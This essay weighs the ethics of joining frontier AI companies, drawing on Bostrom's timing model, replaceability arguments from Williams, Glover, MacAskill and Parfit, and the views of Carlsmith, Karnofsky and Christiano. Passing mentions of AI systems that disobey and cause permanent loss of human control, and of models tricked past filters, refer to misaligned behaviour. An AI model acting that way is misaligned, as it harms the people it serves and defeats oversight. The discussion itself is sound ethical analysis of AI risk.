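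The engineer can defend her work using the same assumptions. If it brings a safe superintelligence forward by one hour, she saves about 7,000 lives. If it also adds one in a million to the risk of extinction, it causes 8,000 expected deaths. These figures are so close that a small change in either estimate could determine whether her work causes more expected deaths than it prevents.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates the best delay, meaning the one that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. He assumes that researchers remove a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 20% and they remove a tenth of what remains each year, his tables put the best delay at eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is about nine years. When researchers make no progress, waiting gains nothing, so the best choice in the model is to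 build at once, even at a risk of 95%. The best delay is also short when progress is very fast, because researchers soon remove most of the risk.

These delays are short partly because Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. He gets this figure by assuming that everyone has 40 years left on average and the same chance of dying in each year. Most people are fairly young and will die late in those 40 years, so the actual death rate today is less than a third of his. Putting 0.75% into his formula instead raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from nothing to nearly five years for a starting risk of 10%. The correct delays are somewhat shorter than these, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but they are still much longer than his.

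Bostrom also recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for some months or a few years ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system and can test it before releasing it widely.

He warns that a badly managed pause could make things worse. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If companies kept improving chips during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast afterwards. A short pause could also turn into a permanent ban, and then nobody would get the cures.

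### People who dislike risk

Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they live twice as long or die immediately, even though the toss wouldn't change their life expectancy. Bostrom uses this example to show that most people are averse to risk when their lives are at stake. Someone who would refuse the coin toss would also refuse a 90% chance of death in return for a 10% chance of living 400 years.

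Her limit depends on how much better she thinks the longer life would be. Applying the typical degree of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics research lowers her limit from 90% to about 82%. But that research concerns lives of ordinary length, so it is a poor guide to how much anyone would value a fourth century of life. Her limit is 50% if she thinks 400 years would be only twice as good as 40, and 20% if she thinks they would be only a quarter better.

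The best time to build superintelligence can also depend on how impatient people are. Bostrom considers people who value each year 3% less than the one before it. If there is a 50% risk that researchers cannot reduce, and life after superintelligence is no better than life now, this impatience changes the best choice in his model from building at once to never building. But if life afterwards would be much better, impatience becomes a reason to build sooner.

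### Who gets the extra years

The 0.75% figure is an average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year, so if she thinks only of herself, she should welcome a year's delay that lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying this year should want the delay only if it lowers that risk by about five points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. Jones likewise expects poor people to be more willing to gamble on AI, because extra money is worth more to them. If society gives priority to the worst off, it has a reason to hurry.

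That conclusion assumes that the benefits would reach them. Suppose the farmer in Chad also has 40 years left, but only a one in ten chance of getting the treatment that would let her live another 400 years. The highest risk she should accept falls from 90% to 47%. If her chance of treatment is one in 100, it falls to about 8%, and if she has no chance, she shouldn't accept any risk. An engineer who is sure of getting the treatment could reasonably accept a gamble that the farmer should refuse.

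### Counting people who are not yet born

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his paper, but says anyone deciding what is best overall would have to consider them. Including them makes waiting much more attractive. If humanity could last another million years, a one-year delay would use up a millionth of that time. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.0001 percentage points.

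That figure ignores the other dangers humanity faces in the meantime. If nuclear war, pandemics and the like have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove that danger, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021) examines this trade-off in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Someone who cares about future generations can still have a reason to hurry, but it comes mostly from protection against other dangers, because a short delay in finding cures would do future people very little harm.

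One of Jones's results seems to contradict this. When he gives the future much more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to about 91%, because every later generation also lives longer. But he again compares AI now with no AI ever. If people built it ten years later, nearly all of those generations would still live longer, and more of them would be likely to exist.

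Decker thinks only the preferences of people alive now should count. Any small change in events alters who is conceived, so there is no fixed group of future people to consult. At most, this shows that extinction wrongs no particular unborn person. It could still be bad if nobody were born, as Sidgwick believed, though Narveson disagreed. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that if earlier generations had counted only themselves, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

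### How much safety a year of delay buys

Bostrom's paper angered some people who worry about AI. Häggström reads it as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Carlsmith thinks humanity will eventually need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to come anywhere near its full potential. But he denies that its direct benefits, such as better medicine and economic growth, currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence. He thinks even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for a better understanding of safety. In his view, the only viable justification left is that somebody else would build superintelligence anyway.

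Carlsmith's reply can hold even if some risk remains after a delay. Suppose the risk is 15% today. Over a three-year delay, an average person has a little over a 2% chance of dying from other causes. If researchers cut the risk to 13% in that time, she is slightly more likely to survive to see a safe superintelligence than if companies had built it immediately. If they cut it to 8%, she is much better off. Carlsmith doesn't estimate how much safer a delay would make the technology, so a selfish person who expects little progress could reasonably disagree with him.

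The disagreement therefore depends on how large the risk is and what share of it researchers could remove each year. If we count only people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 20% and researchers can remove a tenth of it each year, a year's delay lowers it by two points, well above the threshold. If the risk is 2% and they progress at the same rate, delay lowers it by only 0.2 points, and building at once is better. At a risk of 10%, researchers would have to remove about 7.5% of it each year for delay to be worthwhile.

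Nobody has measured that rate. If Bostrom is right that researchers will learn most from the finished system, a year's delay now is worth less than one just before release. Carlsmith thinks the best available plan relies on luck or on using AI systems to solve the safety problem very quickly, even though people will find it increasingly hard to check those systems' work. If he is right, extra time could be valuable at any stage. A year's delay could lower the risk considerably if companies stopped training larger models and put their best researchers on safety, but it might raise the risk if the work moved to a secret military laboratory.

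## The argument that someone else would do the work anyway

The one justification Carlsmith doesn't reject is that somebody else would build superintelligence anyway. That argument is about companies and their rivals, but an engineer with a job offer could make a similar one about her own work. She could argue that if she declines, she will give up the salary, but another engineer will take the job, the company will build the same model, and everyone will face the same danger.

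If she is right, her counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if she doesn't, is close to zero. But almost anyone could make the same excuse. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (first published in English in 1975 as "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It"), observes that there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer, a gas chamber guard or a police torturer. Most people would not take the excuse seriously from a torturer, but consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, seem to have no grounds for objecting if the results are the same either way.

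### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams describes a harder case in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife's job is straining the family, which includes small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that does research for chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such warfare. The older chemist replies that the laboratory won't close if George refuses, and that the post will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research faster.

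George would do some good by taking the job, because he would slow the research down. A utilitarian, a consequentialist who judges results by how happy they make people, thinks George should obviously accept. Williams thinks this answer is wrong.

Williams traces the mistake to an idea he calls negative responsibility. If only results matter, people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, if George refuses and the keener chemist develops a worse weapon, George is as responsible for it as if he had made it. Williams thinks each person has a special responsibility for his own actions, and that utilitarians ignore this.

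His objection from integrity builds on this. A person can give up some aims, such as tastes, without losing much, but others are commitments on which he has built his life. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of those commitments. A utilitarian adds the satisfaction George gets from it to everyone else's satisfactions and tells him to drop it if the total is against him. Here the total is against him only because of what another chemist would do. Williams finds it absurd to expect George to abandon his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans change the sum. George would then be acting on a calculation instead of on what he believes, and Williams calls this an attack on his integrity in the most literal sense.

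Williams rejects the support a utilitarian might offer him by pointing out that the job would make George miserable. If taking the job is otherwise for the best, George's guilt is a mistake by utilitarian standards, and a consistent utilitarian should give it no weight. George feels bad because he believes the work is wrong, and he needs to know whether that belief is correct.

Williams accepts that people may sometimes do something terrible to prevent something worse. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives, and their captain offers to free 19 of them if a visitor called Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, though he says this is not obvious. He suggests it may matter that the captives are real people standing in front of Jim. George can only hope to slow some research by an unknown amount, for the benefit of people nobody can identify.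 An engineer who is merely replaceable has an even weaker case than George for taking her job, because she would not slow anything down.

### The consequentialist reply

Glover thinks someone who refuses to do the work to keep his hands clean often harms other people by doing so. He tells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel starts to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of it too, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover thinks anyone who protects his own virtue when other people die as a result is somewhat like her.

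He also denies that people lose their integrity whenever they overrule a moral feeling. A man may be revolted by experiments on animals, think about what the research contributes to medicine, and decide that his first reaction was exaggerated. An atheist raised to go to church may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, and is right to ignore the feeling.

George's case differs from the atheist's because George still believes that the weapons are evil, whereas the atheist no longer believes that he should be in church. But Glover is right that a sincere commitment does not automatically outweigh other people's lives. If George knew that refusing the job would lead to a thousand extra deaths, it would be hard to defend his refusal by appealing to his integrity. The older chemist offers him nothing so definite, and the less certain the benefit, the more reasonable it is for George to act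 on his convictions.

MacAskill (2014) also points out, in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, that the objection from integrity applies only to people who have the relevant convictions. An engineer who has never objected to superintelligence betrays nothing by helping to build it. Even a person with strong convictions may serve them by taking a job that seems to violate them. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing. The objection therefore cannot show that AI work is wrong for everyone. It mainly gives people who already fear the technology a reason to refuse, and if only they refuse, the companies will hire people who worry less.

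### How much difference one recruit makes

MacAskill imagines a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week, not ten. The harm a worker does can be counted the same way, by subtracting the harm a replacement would have done.

Suppose a recruit would add 10 units of progress to a company's models and the next-best candidate would add 9. If the company would otherwise hire that candidate, her net effect is 1. But if there is a 30% chance that the post would stay empty, her expected effect is

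0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7

Suppose a recruit would add *a*, her replacement would add *b*, and the chance that the post would stay empty if she declined is *p*. Her expected effect is then *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*. The table gives the result for a recruit who would add 10.

| Chance that the post stays empty | Next-best candidate adds 9 | Next-best candidate adds 7 | Next-best candidate adds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
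| 0% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

A delay in filling the post has a similar effect. If the company needed four months to find someone else, a third of the first year's work would not get done.

Small net effects can still matter when the stakes are high. Suppose 10 units of progress add one in a million to the risk of extinction, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and that the risk rises in proportion to progress. Even after replaceability has removed most of the harm, a recruit with a net effect of 1 unit then causes 800 expected deaths, and one with a net effect of 3.7 units causes 2,960.

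The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, used to cite replaceability as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It withdrew that defence in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The post argues that an employer often can't find a suitable substitute at the same salary, and that the best candidate may be much better than the next. Even if replaceability halves the harm someone does in a very harmful job, the remaining harm is still large.

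Those observations are from 2015 and cover skilled jobs in general, so they don't show how scarce frontier AI researchers are now. But a recruit can learn a good deal about her own post. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her. She can also ask how long the post has been open and see whether the company will pay more to get her. If it raises its offer by $500,000, it presumably expects her to be worth at least that much more than the next candidate. It might be paying partly to keep her away from a rival, but that would make little sense if the rival could easily find someone just as good. If 50 equally good people have applied, the company has no reason to raise its offer. So the people companies try hardest to recruit have the weakest grounds for saying that their work makes no difference.

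### Where the replacement comes from

The simple subtraction also leaves out what the replacement would otherwise be doing. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012), a thesis on replaceability, points out that if a company hires its second choice, that person leaves a gap somewhere else, another person fills that gap, and so on.

Suppose our recruit declines, and the company hires a rival's engineer, who adds 9 units of progress. The rival replaces him with a third company's employee, who adds 8, and the third company hires someone from outside frontier AI, who adds 7. The three posts now produce 9 + 8 + 7 = 24 units. If the recruit had accepted, they would have produced 10 + 9 + 8 = 27. She therefore adds 3 units to the industry, though subtracting her replacement's 9 from her 10 gives only 1. When every post gets filled, she adds the difference between her own contribution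 and that of the last person the industry brings in.

By the same reasoning, she takes little away from the industry if she turns down one frontier AI company to join another. Her effect on the industry depends mostly on whether she works in frontier AI at all.

A recruit's alternatives also matter. Glover notes that a scientist who turns down weapons research can look for a more useful project. If she takes the post instead, the rival candidate may not care whether his next job is useful. A recruit who would otherwise do valuable medical research should count the loss of that research against joining the AI company, even if she is completely replaceable there.

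If someone else would have done the work anyway, a worker deserves less credit for its benefits as well as less blame for its harms. A safety researcher prevents much less harm than she appears to if the runner-up for her job would have been nearly as good. An engineer who does both safety and capabilities work can't fairly claim all the good she does while dismissing the harm because someone else would have done it.

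### One bean from every bowl

An employee might instead make the excuse that she is one of 5,000 people and her share of the work is too small to matter. Glover answers this with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. Each takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for one lunch, his share of the total harm.

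The same reasoning applies to tiny chances. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) estimates the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election at about one in 100 million. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit to each American if that candidate wins. Voting is therefore worthwhile if that average is more than half the burden of voting. Parfit adds that nuclear engineers who ignored one-in-a-million chances of disaster would soon cause a disaster, because a reactor has many components and each could fail on any day. Likewise, an AI engineer can't dismiss her contribution merely because it is small.

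But if there had been a 101st bandit outside the village, ready to replace anyone who dropped out, a bandit who stayed at home would not have saved anyone's lunch. Parfit considered a similar case, in which X tricks a man into drinking poison and Y kills him before it takes effect. Both act wrongly, even though neither makes a difference to whether the man dies, since the other would have killed him anyway. Parfit argued that X and Y harm the man together. He proposed that the group that harms someone is the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

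This rule is hard to extend to the recruit and her runner-up. Nobody would have done the work if both had declined, but the runner-up went to work elsewhere and did none of it. It would be odd to say that he harms anybody just because he was willing to take the post. The rule fits a company's actual staff better, but it still has a gap. Parfit describes five people who stand on a platform to rescue 100 trapped miners when four would have been enough. Any four of the five would do, so there is no single smallest group who save the miners. The same problem arises for a company with more engineers than it needs.

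Parfit later gave up this explanation. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. Consequentialists who want to condemn a fully replaceable recruit therefore need another reason. People who believe in moral constraints already have one because, as 80,000 Hours says, most of their theories imply that it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway.

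### If everyone reasons the same way

Suppose a company has one opening and two equally good candidates, Ana and Ben. The job is worth 6 to whoever gets it, in pay and interesting work. The work creates a danger that harms each of them by 4, whoever does it. If both apply, the company tosses a coin, so each can expect a gain of 3 from the job.

| | Ben applies | Ben declines |
|---|---|---|
| Ana applies | Ana −1, Ben −1 | Ana 2, Ben −4 |
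| Ana declines | Ana −4, Ben 2 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

Ana does better for herself by applying, whatever Ben does. If he applies, the danger will come anyway, but applying gives her a chance of the salary, so she expects −1 instead of −4. If he declines, she gets 2 by applying instead of 0. Ben can reason in the same way, so they both apply and expect −1 each, although both would have been better off if neither had applied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice for herself leads to a result that is worse for everyone than if they had all chosen differently.

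If the job were worth only 3, Ana would still apply if Ben did, because −2.5 is better than −4. But she would decline if he declined, because taking the job would leave her at −1 instead of 0. Many people who say "I would stop if everyone else did" are presumably in this position. A public pledge they can trust may be enough to get them to stop, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each person would gain by breaking the pledge.

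An old response to such cases is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this rarely helps. He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of an act has to include what other people will do. Under that description, the scientist is accepting a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise accept. If everyone in exactly that position did so, the results would be no worse, so the test gives the same answer as considering the one scientist's choice alone. Glover adds that ignoring what others will do can be disastrous. A country might give up its nuclear weapons because it would be best if all countries did, and an armed rival might then destroy it.

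A newer version of the idea avoids this problem because it covers only people whose choices are linked. If Ana and Ben think alike, they will probably make the same choice, even though neither influences the other. Ana should then compare only the two cases in which their choices match. The outcome is −1 if both apply and 0 if both decline. Some decision theorists conclude that she should choose as if she were setting a policy for everyone who reasons as she does, and so should decline.

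Carlsmith considers this argument as a reason for Anthropic to drop out of the race. He replies that some developers' stated views suggest they would "charge ahead regardless" of what anyone else did. Their choices are not linked to Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its own decision as a policy for them. The same is true of engineers, some of whom think the danger is imaginary and would take the job whatever Ana and Ben decided.

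A single candidate of that kind is enough to defeat the policy when there is one post, but with many posts the result depends on how many such candidates there are. Suppose the companies have 100 posts, 300 people are qualified, and 60 of them reason like Ana. If those 60 all decline, the companies can still fill every post from the other 240. But if only 120 people are qualified, 60 remain and 40 posts stay empty. The companies would have to leave that work undone or give it to less able people. Carlsmith's reply is therefore weaker for employees than for companies when talent is scarce, because one determined company might build superintelligence alone, while one determined engineer can't do the work of 100.

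The policy argument has other weaknesses. Few people probably choose a job by asking what everyone like them should do, and if only five engineers reason like Ana, only five posts are affected. The people who decline would also tend to be those who worry most about the danger. The 60 who remain might make less progress but take greater risks, like the chemist who would have replaced George.

A refusal can also influence other people. If a respected scientist turns down weapons research on principle, Glover thinks, the work loses a little prestige among her colleagues. He also describes "spirals", in which each person's choice makes the next person more likely to do the same, as when people sell a falling currency because others are selling it. Williams doubted that George could have this kind of influence, since George is obscure and other chemists have probably made up their minds. Glover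 concedes that most people have little such influence. A famous researcher who refuses publicly is more likely to persuade others than a graduate who quietly turns down her first offer.

### What replaceability can excuse

On a consequentialist view, the recruit does nothing wrong by taking the job if her replacement would do exactly the same work and nothing else depends on her choice, because the results would be the same either way. Glover accepts this, but he thinks something else usually depends on her choice, such as the useful work she gives up or the example she sets. He makes an exception for an obscure scientist with a large family to support and almost no chance of another job, but few engineers with an offer from a frontier AI company are in that position.

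Someone who believes in constraints can accept all these calculations and still think the job is wrong, because the recruit would be endangering people who have not agreed to it. The recruit might also be complicit in what the company does, even if her own work changes nothing. But MacAskill describes a case that should make believers in constraints hesitate. An engineer takes a job at a petrochemical company, emits no more carbon than her replacement would have, and gives much of her salary to charity. Her decision makes some people better off and nobody worse off. MacAskill thinks the world's poorest people would all ask her to take the job if they understood the situation.

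This reasoning suits extinction in one respect, because the same people are in danger whoever does the work. But the engineer must do no more harm than her replacement would, and a recruit who adds 10 units where her replacement would add 9 fails that test. The farmer in Chad would rather the company hired the runner-up, and if the benefits will never reach her, she would prefer that nobody did the work. A recruit could pass the test by being worse at the job or by slowing it down. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis inefficiently and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler's example is no defence for someone who does dangerous work as well as she can. Glover warns that people who secretly work slowly have to keep lying about it, and that this habit may spread to the rest of their lives.

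MacAskill's paper ranks careers by the strength of the altruistic reasons for them. He doesn't claim to settle which careers are permissible, and he refuses to defend working as a hitman or a concentration camp guard, even to raise money for charity. A recruit can therefore use his argument to show that her net effect may be small, but it doesn't establish that she may do whatever someone else would have done.

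Blame depends more on the recruit's reasons. Glover separates judging an act from judging the person, so he can admire a man who refuses to shoot a captive and still think the refusal was a mistake. Conversely, a recruit may make almost no difference and still deserve blame, if she knew the work was dangerous and would have taken the job even if she had been irreplaceable. She can check this by asking whether she would decline if the post would otherwise stay empty. If she would still accept, replaceability is not her reason. Carlsmith gives a similar example of a bad justification, that other people will build it anyway, "and I want to be part of the action".

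## The case for working inside a company to lower the risk

Some people who fear extinction join AI companies because they believe their work will make it less likely. They claim that the world is safer with them in the job, not only that someone else would do it if they didn't. This is a much better defence if true, but it is harder to prove.

Carlsmith explained this position at length when he left the foundation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will cause, or play an important part in causing, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He joined anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help.

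### What insiders hope to do

Carlsmith argues that his work on Claude's instructions could be useful even if most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey. He says many cases fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience, and the content of the instructions may affect how well a model follows them. Good instructions could also make it harder for people to use a model to seize power. He thinks his background suits him to this work. After years of writing about AI companies from the outside, he also expects to learn a great deal by working in one, even if he doesn't stay.

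Carlsmith also argues, more generally, that companies at the frontier can do some useful things better than anyone else. They can study the most capable models and publish what they find, including alarming behaviour. They can set an example for the industry, argue for regulation and pauses, and put AI systems to work on alignment when the time is right. But he distrusts any plan that relies on Anthropic doing these things at a crippling cost to its business.

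Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, defends a similar position in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and says himself that he is not a neutral party. He describes three ways in which a leading company can lower the risk:

- It can develop safety measures that are cheap enough for its rivals to copy. For example, Anthropic built filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Karnofsky compares this to solar power, which needed expensive research before it could compete with coal.
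- It can attract talented people by being responsible, so that rivals have to become more responsible to compete for them.
- It can show the world what its models do, which is useful even if no rival changes its behaviour.

Karnofsky wants to improve the situation, but accepts that measures that require few resources won't make it good. He thinks the risk can't become low unless governments play an important role. He says that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause AI development until companies could make a strong case that it was safe to continue.

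He nevertheless rejects the idea that worried people should stay away. If all of them did, he expects AI progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of others want to win the race and would take over most of the money and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown, but he thinks the lost safety work would matter more. He says the same boycott ten years ago would have slowed progress more, but each month gained would have been less useful because so few people were working to make AI safer.

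### Jobs to take and jobs to avoid

80,000 Hours answers "it's complicated" in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024). It says that some jobs at these companies may be among the best ways to reduce the risk, but that the great majority mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI. As a rule of thumb, it advises against work if one of the main effects is to bring more powerful AI sooner, though it allows exceptions.

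It recommends jobs such as alignment research, designing safety policies and protecting models from theft. It advises against building more powerful models, and against sales, marketing, fundraising and most other business roles, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. The choice of company matters less for some jobs than for others. Protecting a powerful model from theft is probably useful even if its owner is irresponsible, but helping an irresponsible company with its public relations is not.

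80,000 Hours thinks the technical jobs that speed up AI the most are those that make models larger. Coxon's former work on pretraining was close to this kind of job. Adapting a finished model for customers does less to advance the next model directly, although the sales help pay for it.

A person might also take a harmful job for a few years to gain skills she could later use for safety. One of 11 people who gave 80,000 Hours anonymous advice argues that she would add little to the harmful field. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only one part in 6,000. The experience might make her far more useful to the much smaller field of AI safety. 80,000 Hours finds some merit in this argument but worries that people could use it to justify unethical acts. The argument also depends on her leaving the harmful job once she has the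 skills.

### Whether safety research has sped up AI

Other people who share Carlsmith's fears advise engineers never to work at a frontier AI company, even on safety. They argue that the company will use whatever it can to build stronger models. Researchers who learn how a model works inside may discover how to make it more efficient. Engineers can even use a test for dangerous abilities as a target for improving those abilities.

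The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a typical version, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on this at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it was a necessary first step towards alignment. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which the bank UBS estimated had about 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

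Christiano defends his decision to work on RLHF at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks researchers would have struggled to study the harder problems of alignment without first trying the basic methods. He guesses that his work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

A critic replied that ChatGPT had the same effect as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF was responsible for most of its success. Christiano gave more weight to the convenient chat format and to improvements in the underlying model. He said that direct comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, only one of which was trained with RLHF, showed a real but modest improvement. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he thought was too erratic to be useful as a product. An outsider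 had guessed that Microsoft trained it on sample conversations without RLHF. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF on ChatGPT's success.

The two men came closer to agreeing about ChatGPT's overall effect. In the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic still thought the harm was greater, partly because the release might have intensified the race between companies.

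Christiano also argues that others would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls this kind of reasoning dangerous. Conjecture argues that markets approach efficiency only under heavy competition, so a useful method may go undeveloped for some time. Another of Christiano's critics noted that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work on it did less good for safety as well as less harm. Christiano answered that it matters when and how people do something. But developing RLHF sooner also meant that products using it arrived sooner.

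Safety research has probably sped up AI at least once. Even so, 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers the risk on balance. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have been "overly purist" about avoiding any contribution to capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides. Whether the work is worth doing depends on how much it improves safety relative to how much it speeds up AI.

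### How much safety an hour costs

Suppose a year's delay would raise the odds of a good outcome by two percentage points. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so someone whose work brings superintelligence forward by one hour lowers the odds by about 2.3 in a million. If every bad outcome is extinction, that is about 18,000 expected deaths. To do more good than harm, her safety work has to raise the odds of a good outcome by more than 2.3 in a million.

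The improvement she needs is

(value of a year's delay) × (hours brought forward) / 8,760

The table gives this break-even point in chances per million.

| Her work brings superintelligence forward by | A year's delay adds 0.2 points | A year's delay adds 2 points | A year's delay adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.23 | 2.3 | 11 |
| One day | 5.5 | 55 | 274 |
| One week | 38 | 384 | 1,918 |

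One hour is a plausible figure for an ordinary researcher. If the field has 6,000 equally productive researchers and progress is proportional to their number, each brings superintelligence forward by about an hour and a half for every year she works. If only a tenth of a safety researcher's work helps capabilities, she brings it forward by about nine minutes per year of work, and she needs to raise the odds by only 0.3 in a million.

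A few people have a much larger effect. If Christiano's "few days" means three, his work on RLHF had to improve the odds by more than 164 in a million to make up for the lost time. If the release of ChatGPT brought superintelligence forward by one to four weeks, OpenAI had to improve them by between 384 and 1,534 in a million. These figures assume that an extra year was worth as much then as it is now. If Karnofsky is right that people did little with extra time then, the required improvements were smaller.

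Her contribution to safety is even harder to estimate. Suppose she has a one in 10,000 chance of making a discovery that raises the odds by five percentage points. Her expected benefit is then five in a million, more than twice the harm from an hour. If her chance is one in 100,000, the expected benefit is only 0.5 in a million, and she does more harm than good. Neither she nor her employer can tell before she starts which estimate is closer to the truth.

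The value of a year's delay is also uncertain and could be negative. 80,000 Hours explains that if chips keep improving during the delay, AI might later advance so fast that researchers have less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe to handle. In that case, bringing AI forward by an hour would be beneficial, and she would have no harm to make up for.

During a year's delay, people would die whom a safe superintelligence would have saved. Counting only people alive today, those deaths cancel about 0.75 percentage points of the gain from the delay. If the delay adds two points, the net gain is 1.25 points, and the value of each hour of delay falls from 2.3 to 1.4 in a million. Someone who also counts future generations would put that value closer to 2.3 in a million.

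Both the benefit and the harm of her taking the job depend on who would otherwise fill it. Suppose she would raise the odds by five in a million and the runner-up would raise them by four, and each would bring superintelligence forward by an hour. Taking the job then has the small benefit of raising the odds by one in a million, with no extra speed-up. If the post would otherwise stay empty, she adds the full five but has to subtract the full 2.3 for the speed-up.

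People can make an informed guess about the hours by looking at how companies have used earlier research. Even so, Christiano called the estimate for his own work a wild guess. Nobody can measure how much a year's delay or one person's research changes the odds, because superintelligence will arrive at most once. People can still use the calculation to check whether their beliefs are consistent. To justify her work, a researcher who thinks that delay is very valuable and that she speeds AI up by a week needs to believe that she also contributes a lot to safety.

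### Whether opponents assume that safety work will fail

People who say nobody should join usually also believe that no company is on course to solve alignment, and that one more researcher will hardly change this. Their critics accuse them of fatalism. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of building a safe superintelligence, and a year's delay would add two percentage points. A recruit who raises the chance to 20.01% adds more than 40 times what would be lost if superintelligence arrived an hour sooner.

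The reply is that researchers outside the companies might do much better if they had more time. If that made a year's delay worth ten percentage points, each day would be worth about 274 in a million. A recruit who brought superintelligence forward by a day would then do more harm than her contribution of 100 in a million could offset. Each side is therefore right under some assumptions. But the critics are correct that a low chance of success does not show that nobody can raise it by a few in a million.

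The argument against joining also relies on some optimism. Extra time is useful only if somebody uses it well, and if humanity will fail whatever anyone does, that time is worth nothing beyond the life people live in it. Opponents of joining mostly hope that governments will agree to halt the race and that independent researchers will find better methods. Carlsmith supports such a halt but does not want to rely on it alone. Many proposals for a pause are meant to buy time for safety research, which someone still has to do.

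Some of this work may have to happen inside the companies. If outsiders discover a safer training method, a company needs employees who understand it and want to use it. Because no finished method exists yet, those employees would have to adapt an unfinished one and notice when it failed. Ordinary engineers could perhaps apply a finished method by following instructions.

### What the job does to the employee

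Another objection is that the job changes the people who take it. An employee surrounded by optimistic colleagues may come to think the danger is smaller, and may drift towards safety projects that also improve the product. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. It adds that high pay and shares that reward people for staying can make it hard to leave (“golden handcuffs”). It advises employees to keep friends outside the company and make sure they can afford to leave.

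Carlsmith has taken several precautions. He published many of his main views about AI before he joined Anthropic, so he and others can see whether those views change. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with his colleagues, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably resign or see his Anthropic shares lose value. He won't promise that his views will never move closer to his colleagues', because they might have good arguments. That is reasonable, but people can find it hard to tell whether an argument has convinced them or they have just got used to it.

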